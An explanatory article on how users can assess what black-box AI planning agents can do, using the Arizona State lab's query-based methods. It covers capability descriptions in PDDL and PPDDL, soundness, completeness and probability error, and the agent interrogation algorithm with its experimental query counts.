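# How users can find out what an AI planning agent can and cannot do, including when its outcomes vary by chance or its abilities change

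## What it means to assess a planning agent

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Examples include a household robot that sets the table, a factory robot that helps workers assemble heavy parts, and a digital assistant that plans a holiday around its user's preferences. Most people who give these agents tasks did not build them and cannot see how they choose their actions. Assessing a planning agent means finding out which tasks it can carry out, under what conditions, and with what results.

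The core methods for letting users do this come largely from one laboratory, the Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots Lab at Arizona State University, whose members have published them since 2019. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, motivate the work with an elderly couple whose household robot learns and adapts to their home. The couple need to know what the robot can do, what their commands will bring about, and when those commands will work. ("Sequential decision-making system" is the group's other name for a planning agent.)

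The same paper describes a simpler case, a cafe robot with three commands: pick up an item at a location, place an item at a location, and move between locations. A new member of staff can guess roughly what "pick-item" means, but she cannot tell from the name whether the robot must already be at the table, whether it can take a second plate while holding the first, or how often a pick fails.

A state is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it holds and whether it has charge. A primitive action is the smallest step the agent can take, such as one motor command. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) represents the agent as a triple ⟨S, A, T⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of primitive actions, and T is a transition function. T(s, a) = s′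 means that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a function Π from S to A, which gives an action for every state. With a black-box agent, the assessor can watch the robot go from s to s′ but cannot inspect the workings that produced the move.

Testing from the outside predates this group's work. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, describes black-box assessment as judging a system purely from its behaviour. The survey's reason for this approach is that systems become difficult, perhaps impossible, to inspect internally as they combine more techniques and behave more randomly. It divides black-box assessment into judgement by human observers, scores on a collection of problems, and matches between systems. None of these quite meets the cafe staff's needs. If a robot completed 80 per cent of a standard set of tasks, the staff would still not know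 whether it could clear table four.

### Primitive actions and capabilities

The staff want to know the robot's capabilities, the higher-level things it can bring about with its own planning or learned behaviour. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava illustrate the difference between capabilities and primitive actions with a small video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player's character, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, fetch a key and leave through a door. The primitive actions of the agent playing the game are keystrokes, and "defeat Ganon" is one of its capabilities.

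Users can learn little about how well the agent will do from a list of its keys. Keystrokes are too fine-grained to mean much to a user. More seriously, the keys only determine which choices are open to the agent. What it achieves with those choices depends on its algorithms, just as a beginner and a champion get different results from the same keys. When developers update the planning software, the agent may therefore gain or lose the ability to "defeat Ganon" even though its keys stay the same. In the cafe, picking up an item is a capability, and the motor commands underneath it are the primitive actions. An update could change which bowls the robot manages to lift without changing any motor command.

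The literature uses the word "functionality" inconsistently. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025), a conference tutorial, uses it for the set of primitive actions. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) uses it for what an agent can do and when, which is what changes in that study.

### Why a list of commands is not enough

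In the cafe example, the robot can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, it has charge, and both it and the item are at the right location. The command's name only hints at these conditions and leaves out the possible results, such as the robot having no charge left.

With a human worker, people fill such gaps by asking. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) imagine a customer who asks a delivery person whether refrigerated food can travel in a regular bag. A yes in summer would worry her. She can think of that question because she knows how groceries spoil and what people overlook, but she doesn't know what mistakes to expect from a robot. In the video-game paper, Verma and colleagues remark that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often do not know which questions would reveal its limits. They assume this rather than demonstrate it,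 though it is easy to believe.

Asking about everything is no way out, because the number of possible answers explodes. Take one command and one true-or-false property of the world, such as "the arm is empty". Before the command, the property may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter. Afterwards it may become true, become false, or stay as it was. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. *Asking the Right Questions* excludes two of them as redundant (a property that must already be true cannot also become true, and likewise for false), which leaves 7. With c commands and p properties there are then

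7^(c × p)

candidate descriptions of the agent. Two commands and five properties already give 7^10, or about 280 million. The cafe robot has three commands, and the 2023 paper describes its world with five kinds of property, so even if each kind counts only once per command the total is 7^15, roughly 4.7 trillion. This is before anyone attaches probabilities to the outcomes.

In the Arizona State methods, software picks a small number of informative tests, the agent carries them out, and the software works out a description of the agent from the results. Asking the agent whether it needs each property to be true would be slow and, for many agents, pointless. An agent that acts through a simulator may have no record of the conditions and effects of its actions, so it can only try a command.

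### Assessment by the user

In conventional verification, a designer states a safety property and checks the program against it before the machine ships. In the tutorial's example, a model car's velocity must stay between 0 and 20 throughout its route and be zero when it reaches the end. This works when the designer knows both the program and the task. A planning agent gets its task later, from its user, and by then it may have adapted in ways the designer didn't foresee. Verma notes in *Data Efficient Algorithms and Interpretability Requirements for Personalized Assessment*, a summary of his doctoral project, that adaptation to a user's preferences invalidates what people knew about the system when it was designed. Srivastava and Verma conclude that assessment must be continual and specific to the deployment and the user.

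The aim goes back to *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (2021) by Siddharth Srivastava, who leads much of this research. The paper starts from the principle that an AI system should be easy for its operators to use safely. An operator is anyone the system allows to give it instructions. For a self-driving car, that could be every passenger, or only adults who have passed an exam.

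Srivastava objects that this first principle ignores training. If a system causes harm, its maker can always reply that the user was not trained enough to count as an operator, and the system still passes. The principle can also allow very demanding training requirements. Industrial robots, for example, are acceptably safe because only skilled engineers change what they do, while other workers stay out of reach. Srivastava therefore proposes a second principle, that a system should "make it easy for its operators to learn how to use it safely". Operators are now the people qualified to *start learning*, and the system becomes responsible for teaching them. Evaluators would have to ask what a learner must already know, what the training costs, and whether it can happen on the job.

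Srivastava does not demand this of every system. A robot vacuum cleaner needs almost no skill and does little damage, so the first principle is enough. The second matters for systems that take many different tasks from many people who are not AI experts, such as household robots. The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and it leaves the question of how to measure ease of learning to later research. It does suggest connecting the agent to a simulator, giving it high-level instructions and recording how it responds, an approach the later methods adopt. Srivastava argues that this interface demands little extra from developers, because they already test their systems in simulators and any such system must accept instructions anyway.

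### What a query-based assessment needs

A query tests the agent by giving it a starting state and a plan or policy to carry out from that state. To pose queries and interpret the responses, the assessment software needs a user vocabulary, a way to run the agent and, in some methods, a list of command names.

The user vocabulary is a set of predicates, the true-or-false properties the user thinks in. For the cafe, these include "the robot is at the red table" and "the robot is holding the can". A small program computes each predicate's truth value from the raw state. In a simulated world of blocks, for instance, "a is on b" might count as true whenever a is higher than b and both have the same horizontal coordinates. Verma and colleagues use this example to show that vocabularies can be inaccurate. Under this definition, a block two levels up the stack would also count as "on" the bottom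 one. The agent does not need to know the vocabulary. Users may learn theirs through training, or researchers may elicit it from them with separate methods.

Assessors usually run the agent in a simulator, because failures in the real world can cause harm, such as when a cafe robot drops hot soup. However, a simulator that differs from the real cafe will mislead the assessor. Where failure is harmless, the tests can take place in the real world. *Asking the Right Questions* also mentions agents with a reliable built-in simulator, which could answer questions about what would happen if they followed a plan. The resulting description would reflect the agent's assessment of itself. Developers have some reason to cooperate with simulator-based testing, because it lets outsiders examine a system without seeing its internal software.

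The methods differ in whether they need a list of the agent's commands. The 2019 and 2023 papers both require one, and Verma and colleagues argue that this adds no burden, since an agent without known commands would be unusable. The video-game paper doesn't require one. Its software gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through, translates them into the user's vocabulary, and treats each change visible in that vocabulary as a candidate capability. The assessment therefore produces the list of capabilities. Unlike the others, Nayyar and colleagues' method needs a description of the agent as it used to be.

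### Four kinds of setting

How much an assessor can learn from a test depends on whether the setting is deterministic and whether it is stationary. In a deterministic setting, using a capability in a given state always has the same outcome, while in a stochastic one it can have several, each with some probability. A setting is stationary if the rules that link actions to outcomes stay fixed, and non-stationary if they change over time. If a robot stops picking up plates because its battery is flat, its state has changed but the setting is still stationary, because the rule that the robot needs charge to pick things up is the same as before. The methods published up to 2023 also assume full observability, meaning that nothing relevant about the state is hidden.

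When an agent is deterministic and stationary, the same command given in the same state always has the same result. For example, a simulated delivery truck at the same depot as a parcel loads it every time it is told to. If a command fails once from some state, it will always fail from that state, so the test doesn't need to be repeated. *Asking the Right Questions* and the video-game paper both work under these conditions.

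*Stochastic and stationary.* When the cafe robot tries to pick up an item and all the conditions hold, it ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1. Staff should therefore expect three in ten of these picks to fail, and one failure does not prove that a condition was missing. The 2023 paper covers this case. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) have since learned descriptions with outcome probabilities for several black-box systems in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*. They count foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many recent AI products, as black-box systems.

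A deterministic agent, whose outcomes don't vary by chance, can still be non-stationary, meaning that its abilities change over time. Nayyar and colleagues describe a rover that could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half charged, but needs a full battery after an update. If an assessor starts the rover at the right spot with half a charge and orders a sample, it completes none of the plan. That failure proves the old description out of date, but does not by itself identify the condition that changed. Without the test, mission planners would go on scheduling samples that the rover could not collect. Abilities can also change because sensors and motors break, agents adapt to their surroundings, or users put them to new purposes.

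*Stochastic and non-stationary.* Suppose the cafe robot's gripper wears down until its picks succeed five times in ten instead of seven. A single failed pick cannot show whether the cause was wear or chance. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) addresses chance and change together, but from the agent's side rather than the user's. Its agent explores to fill gaps in its own knowledge, so that it can keep solving tasks while its environment changes. On several benchmarks, the agent needed far fewer samples than the planning and reinforcement-learning systems it was compared with. However, the paper's convergence guarantees apply only when the environment is stationary.

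## How a capability is stated and what makes the statement correct

In the Arizona State methods, a capability's description consists of a name, a set of preconditions and a set of possible effects. Verma and colleagues' description of the cafe robot's "pick-item" command is a good example because it is short enough to give in full.

| Part | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | ?location, ?item | The place and the thing named in the command |
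| Precondition | (empty-arm) | The robot is holding nothing |
| Precondition | (has-charge) | The robot has power |
| Precondition | (robot-at ?location) | The robot is at that place |
| Precondition | (at ?location ?item) | The thing is at that place too |
| Outcome, probability 0.7 | (holding ?item), not (empty-arm), not (at ?location ?item) | The robot now holds the thing, which has left its place |
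| Outcome, probability 0.2 | not (has-charge) | The robot has run out of power |
| Outcome, probability 0.1 | no entry | Nothing has changed |

If a robot has power and an empty arm and is standing where the can is, it will usually pick up the can when told to, but it may run out of power or do nothing instead.

Exactly one outcome occurs per attempt, so under this description the robot never grasps the can and loses its charge in the same attempt. Anything an outcome doesn't mention stays as it was, which Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011) call the frame assumption in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, so the description doesn't need to state that the can is still on the table when the robot's power runs out. The probabilities must add up to 1. A deterministic capability fits the same form, with one outcome of probability 1 (*Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward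 Search and Weighted Model Counting*, 2011).

### From coordinates to readable states

The cafe simulator stores the position of every object as x, y and z coordinates, plus three angles for its orientation. These numbers are hard for staff to read, so the predicates' true-or-false tests convert them into a readable state, which is the list of facts that are true. In a cafe with three locations and two items, the robot's arm may be empty, and the robot may have charge. The robot may be at any of the three locations, each item may be at any of the three, and the robot may be holding either item. That makes 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 13 possible facts.

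Planning researchers call this step abstraction. Formally, it is a function f from the set X of detailed states onto a smaller set S of readable ones. If someone slides the can two centimetres to the left, the coordinates change but the 13 facts do not, so f maps both arrangements to the same readable state. Staff can follow the resulting description, but it omits any difference those two centimetres might have made to the gripper.

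The question marks in the notation are placeholders, so one description covers all 200 pick-item commands that staff could give in a cafe with 10 locations and 20 items. It also covers any table the cafe buys later. Pasula and colleagues regard this generality as crucial for planning languages, since describing each object's behaviour separately is usually very inefficient. However, the description treats all items alike unless a predicate distinguishes them.

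A description in this form can also mention only the objects that the command names, so the pick-item description cannot refer to the jug beside the can. The 2023 paper gives the robot's command for moving a source and a destination, whereas the conference slides by Verma and colleagues list only a destination. With the destination alone, the description could state where the robot arrives but not which place it has left. Pasula and colleagues avoid this restriction by letting their rules refer to objects by role, such as "the thing under the block", but this makes the rules harder to read.

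### PDDL and PPDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) dates from 1998 and is a common notation for planning problems. A PDDL domain file lists the predicates and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. A second file describes one problem's objects, starting state and goal. Planning software can read the two files and search for a plan. In basic PDDL, every effect is certain and is just a list of facts that become true and facts that become false.

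Probabilistic PDDL, or PPDDL, followed in 2004 and lets an action have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. The same action can have both certain and uncertain effects. In a driving example from Verma and colleagues, moving a vehicle always takes it from one location to the next, and with probability 0.8 it also causes a flat tyre. The vehicle then cannot move until someone changes the tyre, which requires a spare at that location.

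Users don't need to read either language. For their video-game study, Verma and colleagues translated each description into English, using a fixed template for each predicate. Later work by Bramblett and colleagues still uses PDDL-style descriptions, now for foundation models.

### Comparison with a success rate

Suppose the staff knew only that 70 per cent of picks succeed. They would naturally send the robot to try again after a failure, and if the attempts were independent, it would succeed within two tries 91 per cent of the time and within three tries 97 per cent. The full description gives a much lower chance, because a robot that has lost its charge cannot pick up anything. A second attempt is possible only when the first changed nothing, which happens one time in ten, so the probability of success within two tries is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.77. Even with unlimited tries, the probability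 only approaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78, unless someone recharges the robot.

The description also lets staff work out what will happen in situations nobody has tested. For example, if the robot successfully picks up a can, it cannot then pick up a plate, because the can fills its arm and every pick requires an empty arm. Staff could not work this out from a success rate for picks. They need to give a "place-item" command between the two picks.

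A robot's success rate depends on both the robot and the test conditions. If an assessor runs 100 trials and the robot's arm is already full in 40 of them, the robot will succeed about 42 times. If a colleague empties the arm before each of 100 trials, it will succeed about 70 times. Both measurements are correct, but neither rate carries over to everyday use, where the arm may be full more or less often than in the tests.

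Success rates have the advantage that they need no vocabulary and do not assume that a short list of outcomes covers everything. If the robot fails for a reason nobody thought of, its success rate still falls. A description can be wrong in many more places, and several of the errors start with its vocabulary.

### What a limited vocabulary hides

Verma and colleagues' user vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has seven predicates, which cover the positions of objects, walls and clear cells, whether Link has the key or has escaped, whether Ganon is alive, and what Link is next to. None of them records which way Link is facing. But Link moves in the direction it faces, and the keystroke that defeats Ganon works only when Link faces the monster. Two game states can therefore have the same description in the user's vocabulary but change differently after the same keystroke. Someone following the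 game in that vocabulary would see the keystroke sometimes work and sometimes fail, although the game involves no chance.

The description of "defeat Ganon" is still correct despite this gap, because Link can turn round first. Verma and colleagues call the general condition local connectivity, which means that the agent's primitive actions can take it between any two detailed states that the vocabulary does not distinguish. They call a capability realizable if, from *every* detailed state that satisfies its preconditions, some sequence of primitive actions leads to the stated result. They prove that the descriptions their method learns are realizable if local connectivity holds and the vocabulary can express a deterministic description. The definition requires only that a suitable sequence exists, not that the agent's own planner would find it. This is a little surprising, because they insist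 that capabilities depend on the planner, though their method does draw its evidence from what the agent actually achieved.

Some hidden properties are beyond the agent's control. Suppose the cafe robot always lifts items under a kilogram, which make up 70% of the cafe's items, and never lifts heavier ones, but the vocabulary has no predicate for weight. An assessor who tries each item once will record a success probability of 0.7, although the robot's behaviour is not random. Staff who believe the figure will keep sending the robot back for a heavy bowl it cannot lift. If the cafe then buys heavier plates, the measured probability will drop even though the robot has not changed.

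Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, determine when such gaps cause problems. They begin with a gripper whose "place" action moves a block only if the block is in the gripper, and then delete the predicate "in gripper" from the vocabulary. Placing now seems to move the block only sometimes, but the result depends on whether the gripper picked the block up beforehand. The description is no longer Markovian, meaning that the current readable state is not enough to determine what can happen next. Describing the two results as chance outcomes is a poor fix, because it implies that no plan can guarantee to move the block, when picking it up and then placing it works every time.

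They also prove that a deterministic system stays deterministic after abstraction if the vocabulary keeps every predicate that appears in any action's precondition. So whoever chooses the vocabulary should start from what the agent's actions depend on, which may differ from what users care about. This is hard to do for a black-box agent, because outsiders don't have a list of those predicates.

A gap can also make a description false. In the standard textbook blocks world, a robot can pick up a block whenever its gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block, but a real arm also needs a clear path to the block. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the textbook rule would suit a robot that was infinitely tall, or hung from an infinitely high ceiling, and lifted things by suction or magnetism. The cafe robot's five predicates have the same gap, since none of them records whether a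 jug is blocking the arm.

Software can define some missing predicates from the ones it already has. Pasula and colleagues found that the usual predicates for blocks were not enough to model a simulated world with realistic physics accurately. For example, putting a block on a tall stack is likely to topple it, but a rule cannot express this without some notion of height. Their learning program builds such notions from simpler ones, and can define a stack's height from facts about which block is on which. This works only if the missing property follows from the existing predicates, so the program could not work out a bowl's weight from facts about which object is on which.

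### Soundness and completeness

Verma and colleagues define correctness by comparing the learned description, M, with T′, the agent's true behaviour as expressed in the predicates. Researchers can make this comparison in experiments because they built the simulated agents and know T′, but a cafe owner doesn't know T′. The unit of comparison is a transition ⟨s, c, s′⟩, in which using capability c in state s leads to state s′.

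M is *sound* if every transition with a nonzero probability in M also has a nonzero probability in T′. It is *complete* if every transition with a nonzero probability in T′ also has one in M. If the robot never breaks cans, a description of pick-item that includes an outcome in which the can breaks is unsound. A description that leaves out the outcome in which nothing changes is incomplete. The 2023 paper also gives pick-item in a notation without probabilities. That version lists only the held item and the lost charge, so it is incomplete compared with the version that has three outcomes.

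A description that omits the precondition "has charge" is unsound, because it allows picks by a robot with a flat battery. One that adds a needless precondition, such as "the item is on the red table", is incomplete, because it rules out picks that the robot can do. Verma and colleagues also restate the two definitions for cases where T′ is itself a PPDDL model. A sound description then contains no precondition or effect that T′ lacks, and a complete one lacks none that T′ contains. This restatement classifies mistakes about outcomes in the same way but reverses the classification of mistakes about preconditions, so omitting "has charge" now makes a description incomplete.

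Verma and colleagues prove that the description their method produces before estimating probabilities is sound even if the vocabulary contains only some of the predicates needed to express T′, and complete if it contains them all. Their proof of soundness relies on the restated version. For users, soundness means that every listed condition is real, though the listed conditions may not be enough for the command to work.

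In the video-game paper, which covers deterministic agents, the counterpart of soundness is realizability. A description is complete with respect to a set of recorded runs if every change in those runs is accounted for by some capability.

### Getting the probabilities right

Soundness and completeness depend only on which probabilities are above zero. Suppose an assessor learns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three outcomes of pick-item, and the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The learned description is sound and complete because it has the right preconditions and outcomes. A description with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would also be sound and complete, but staff who read it would conclude that the robot was nearly useless. Verma and colleagues therefore call a description "correct" only if it is sound, complete and has the same probabilities as T′.

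To measure how far off the probabilities are, they use what they call variational distance, as Pasula and colleagues had done before them:

δ(T′, M) = (1/|D|) × Σ |P_T′(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c)|

D is a set of test transitions generated from T′, |D| is the number of transitions, and the sum runs over all of them. For each transition, the assessor calculates the difference between the probability of its result in T′ and in M.

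In the example the gap is 0.1 for a held item, 0.1 for a lost charge and 0 for no change. Because the test transitions come from the true behaviour, about 70 per cent of them will be successful picks, 20 per cent lost charges and 10 per cent no change. The expected average is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09.

Standard total variation distance instead adds up the gaps once per possible outcome, without weighting them, and halves the sum: ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. This is the most by which the two sets of probabilities can differ on any event. The gap for a single outcome cannot exceed it, so the paper's average cannot exceed it either when a test covers one capability in one state.

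The difference between 0.09 and 0.1 is trivial, but other errors separate the two measures further.

| Learned probabilities (held / charge lost / no change) | Sound | Complete | Expected sample average | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 | yes | yes | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | yes | no | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.05, and 0.05 for a broken item | no | yes | 0.005 | 0.05 |

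The description that leaves out an outcome has a better sample average than the complete one in the top row, although their total variation distances are equal. Rare outcomes seldom appear in the sample, and invented ones never do. The sample average falls further below the total variation distance when there are many outcomes. Suppose a capability has ten equally likely results, and the description gives five of them a probability of 0.2 each and the rest zero. Every gap is then 0.1, so the sample average is also 0.1, but the total variation distance is 0.5.

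A missing precondition may have no effect on the sample average. If D contains only commands that the robot was able to carry out, it contains no picks with a flat battery, so a description that omits "has charge" could still score a perfect 0.

Verma and colleagues use an approximate measure to compare their method with a rival learning system, because the rival's rules do not fit the formula. They draw 3,500 random transitions from the true behaviour, use each learned description to generate a result for the same state and command, and count how often the generated result differs from the true one. For capabilities with chance outcomes, a lower figure on this measure does not always mean a more accurate description. On pick-item, a perfect description would differ from the truth 46 per cent of the time, since two independent draws match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A description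 in which every pick succeeds would score better, differing only 30 per cent of the time.

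## How questions to the agent reveal what it can do

### Why watching is not enough

The easiest way to find out what an agent can do is to log what it does. When the agent is deterministic and its setting is stationary, each success in the log establishes a lasting fact about its abilities. For example, if the cafe robot has once picked up a can with the lights off, picking up a can does not require light.

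The log is much less useful for conditions that never vary. Suppose the staff plug the robot in every night, so that it has charge whenever someone sends it for a plate. Even after a thousand successful picks, nobody can tell from the log whether picking up a plate requires charge. To show that a condition is necessary, someone has to see the command fail when only that condition is false. People who work with a robot every day learn to avoid such failures, so the log contains few of them.

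*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes two mistakes that a passive learner can make because it only watches the agent. It can mistake a coincidence for a requirement. If a delivery truck has only ever set off from blue depots, the learner may conclude that a depot must be blue before the truck can leave it. Some programs guard against this by deleting every condition that no command changes, such as the colour of a depot, but that stops working once the agent has a command for painting depots. A passive learner can also miss a requirement. If all the recorded trips stay within one city, it cannot tell whether the start and the destination have to be in the same city. A description learned by watching may therefore be neither sound nor complete.

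A cautious learner can list as a precondition every fact that held before all the successful attempts. If the vocabulary is adequate, the list will contain every real precondition along with the coincidences. A user who follows it will never send the robot on a task it cannot do, but she will leave some of its abilities unused, for instance by never asking it to deliver a red crate. She will also get a wrong idea of what the robot depends on, and Verma and colleagues doubt that the list would necessarily shrink to the correct one as the log grows.

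Verma and Srivastava cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that passive observation, no matter how extensive, reveals only which things occur together. An active learner can instead choose the situations it observes. For example, it can drain a simulated robot's battery, leave everything else unchanged, and tell the robot to pick up an object.

### The agent interrogation algorithm

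Verma and colleagues introduced the agent interrogation algorithm in *Asking the Right Questions* (published in its final form in 2021) to choose which situations an active learner should try. The algorithm needs the list of commands, the user vocabulary and a collection of starting states. It assumes that a correct description exists in which every effect is certain and all of a command's preconditions must hold together, which excludes commands that work if either of two conditions holds.

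A description of this kind is like a form in which every command has two blanks for each predicate, one in its precondition and one in its effect. Each blank takes one of the three possible entries already counted, such as "must be true" for a precondition.

Placeholders in a predicate add blanks because each one can be filled in several ways. Suppose a command for loading a truck names a package, a truck and a location. In the predicate "x is at y", x and y could each be any of the three, which gives nine versions. These include "the location is at the package", which makes no sense but which the software doesn't exclude. The software that the researchers ran leaves out only the three versions in which a thing is at itself. For a robot with a single command, driving a truck from one place to another, and two predicates, "the truck is at this place" and "this place is blue", there are four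 versions with two blanks each, or eight blanks in total.

The algorithm begins with an empty form and fills in one blank at a time. It makes three copies of the form, one for each possible entry in that blank, and compares the copies in pairs. For each pair it looks for a distinguishing query, to which the two copies predict incompatible answers. It runs the query on the agent and discards the copy that the result contradicts. Normally one copy remains, and the algorithm moves on to the next blank.

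The search is feasible because the algorithm works with partly filled forms. When it discards a copy, it also discards every completed form that copy could have produced, which is three forms if one blank is left, nine if two are left, and so on. If the form has eight blanks, rejecting a copy after filling its first blank rules out 3^7 = 2,187 completed forms.

### A worked example

The 2023 paper by Verma and colleagues reuses this procedure and illustrates it with the command move-vehicle, which works only if the robot has charge and is at the place it has been told to leave. The assessor does not have this rule, but it does have an example of a state in which the command works, with the robot charged and in the right place. Two tests are then enough for the algorithm to fill in the blank for "has charge" in the command's precondition.

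| Test | If charge must be true | If charge must be false | If charge does not matter | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, at the starting place | moves | stays | moves | moves |
| Not charged, at the starting place | stays | moves | moves | stays |

The robot's success in the first test rules out the candidate that requires a flat battery, and its failure in the second rules out the candidate in which charge does not matter. The algorithm fills in the blank with "must be true" and moves on to "the robot is at the starting place". The three new candidates all require charge. (The paper prints one of them with "has charge" negated, presumably by mistake, since the first round already established that charge is required.) This time the informative test is to tell a charged robot to leave the kitchen while it is standing in the hall.

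Each failure is informative only because the test changed only one fact from a state in which the command worked. If the assessor had both drained the battery and moved the robot to the hall, either change could have caused the failure.

Effects are usually easier to determine, because the assessor can compare the states before and after a successful command. If the robot was in the kitchen and no longer is, the command has made "the robot is in the kitchen" false. A fact that was true before and is still true is harder to classify, since the command may have left it unchanged or may always make it true. Distinguishing these cases requires a run that starts with the fact false. No such run exists for "has charge", because an uncharged robot does not move, so the distinction has no practical effect in that case.

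### How the software finds a test

A person could choose these tests by hand for two predicates, but with dozens, the useful starting state may be several commands away from any state the assessor has. Verma and colleagues therefore turn the search for a query into a planning problem.

The software builds a joint model that keeps two copies of every fact, one for each of the two candidate descriptions. A command is available in the joint model if at least one candidate allows it. If both allow it, each copy changes as its candidate predicts. If only one allows it, a marker becomes true. The goal is any state in which the two copies differ on some fact or the marker is true. Ordinary planning software can then search for a sequence of commands that reaches the goal. That sequence, together with its starting state, is the distinguishing query. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem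 has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists, and that the plan always ends with the command under examination. In their experiments, no plan was longer than three commands.

The agent answers a query with the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. For example, if a delivery agent is told to load the same package into the same truck twice, it completes one step and ends with the package in the truck. The second step fails because the package is no longer at the depot.

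A test may fail to decide between two candidates when their forms are still partly blank. Suppose the algorithm is working out whether the load command puts the package in the truck, and has not yet reached the blank for "the package is at the depot". Neither candidate mentions where the package is, so the algorithm may start the test with a truck at the depot but no package there. The agent then cannot load anything, and because neither candidate includes the reason, the algorithm cannot discard either one. It then searches its collection for a state that contains the same facts plus some others, and in which the agent does carry out the command. By trying the additional facts one at a time, it fills in more blanks of the precondition and can return to the original question.

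Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops and that every description it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true one, meaning they predict the same behaviour. Several such descriptions may remain. In a cafe where the only item is a can, "the arm is empty" and "the robot is not holding the can" are true in exactly the same states, so either could serve as the precondition for picking up the can. If the cafe buys a plate, the two conditions are no longer equivalent, because a robot holding the plate is not holding the can but its arm is full. An assessor therefore needs a test world with as much variety as the real one.

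The starting states matter for the same reason. The researchers collected them by letting the agent wander at random in the simulator, and used at most 60 for each test problem. The algorithm plans only from these states, so it may fail to distinguish two candidates that differ only in a rarely visited situation.

### How many queries it takes

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten simulated agents. Each agent ran on a description that the algorithm could not see, taken from the International Planning Competition, a regular contest for planning software. The problems range from a robot that carries balls between rooms (Gripper) to the card game Freecell. The table lists six of the ten agents, with the number of possible descriptions for each calculated as 7^(c × p), where p now counts every version of a predicate.

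| Test problem | Commands | Predicate versions | Blanks | Possible descriptions (nearest power of ten) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 3 | 5 | 30 | 10^13 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 4 | 9 | 72 | 10^30 | 48 |
| Logistics | 6 | 18 | 216 | 10^91 | 68 |
| Rovers | 9 | 82 | 1,476 | 10^624 | 370 |
| Barman | 17 | 83 | 2,822 | 10^1192 | 357 |
| Freecell | 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 10^845 | 535 |

The number of possible descriptions grows exponentially with the number of blanks, but the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of blanks. In practice it grew more slowly, from two queries for every three blanks in Blocksworld to one for every eight in Barman. The algorithm needed only 17 queries in Gripper because each answer includes a complete final state, which can settle several blanks at once. Seventeen yes-or-no answers could distinguish only 2^17, or about 131,000, descriptions.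 The total effort also includes the random wandering done beforehand to find starting states.

Queries took under 25 milliseconds on average for nine of the ten problems. Freecell queries averaged 2.24 seconds, or about 20 minutes for the whole assessment.

The researchers also ran the algorithm on two agents that report their state as a picture. They wrote image classifiers, small programs that decide from the picture whether each predicate is true. The algorithm again found the correct descriptions, using an average of 201 queries for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and 252 for a game called Doors. Doors has two commands and ten predicate versions, which make 40 blanks, so the algorithm used more than six queries per blank. This contradicts Verma and colleagues' remark that the algorithm never needed as many queries as there are blanks in their experiments. The remark holds for the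 ten planning problems, and they do not explain why Doors differs. The table alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how many queries a new agent will need.

For comparison, Verma and colleagues ran FAMA, a passive learner from 2019, on randomly generated runs of three commands each. They measured accuracy as the share of blanks that each program filled in correctly. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct description sooner than their program did. But its accuracy then rose and fell as more runs arrived, because coincidences in the new data added incorrect preconditions, and it was hard to tell when to stop. FAMA ran out of memory on Barman and Freecell, and it could not learn the correct description on Termes because it assumes that no command requires a fact to be false. The comparison isn't quite even, because FAMA received random runs while their program chose its own. But that choice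 is the advantage they set out to demonstrate, and a log from daily use would probably contain even less variety than random runs.

In the ten planning problems, the agents ran on descriptions of exactly the form the algorithm searches for. The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, and how much effort it takes. They provide little evidence about how it would perform on a robot whose behaviour does not fit that form.

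### Why the learned description is causal

A user who reads that the robot needs charge will assume that charging it can cause it to succeed where it would otherwise fail. Verma and Srivastava set out to prove that this causal reading is justified for descriptions the interrogation algorithm has learned.

Their argument rests on interventions, in which the investigator sets some feature of the world to a chosen value. The algorithm intervenes on the starting state, which reveals preconditions, and on the commands, which reveals effects. For the meaning of "cause" they use a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Applied to the vehicle, "the robot has charge" is an actual cause of its moving if three conditions are met:

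- The robot does have charge and does move.
- If the robot had no charge, and certain other facts stayed as they are, it would not move.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The robot has charge and is blue" fails this condition, because having charge is enough on its own.

The tests in the worked example check the first two conditions directly. The description leaves out any fact that turns out not to matter, which satisfies the third.

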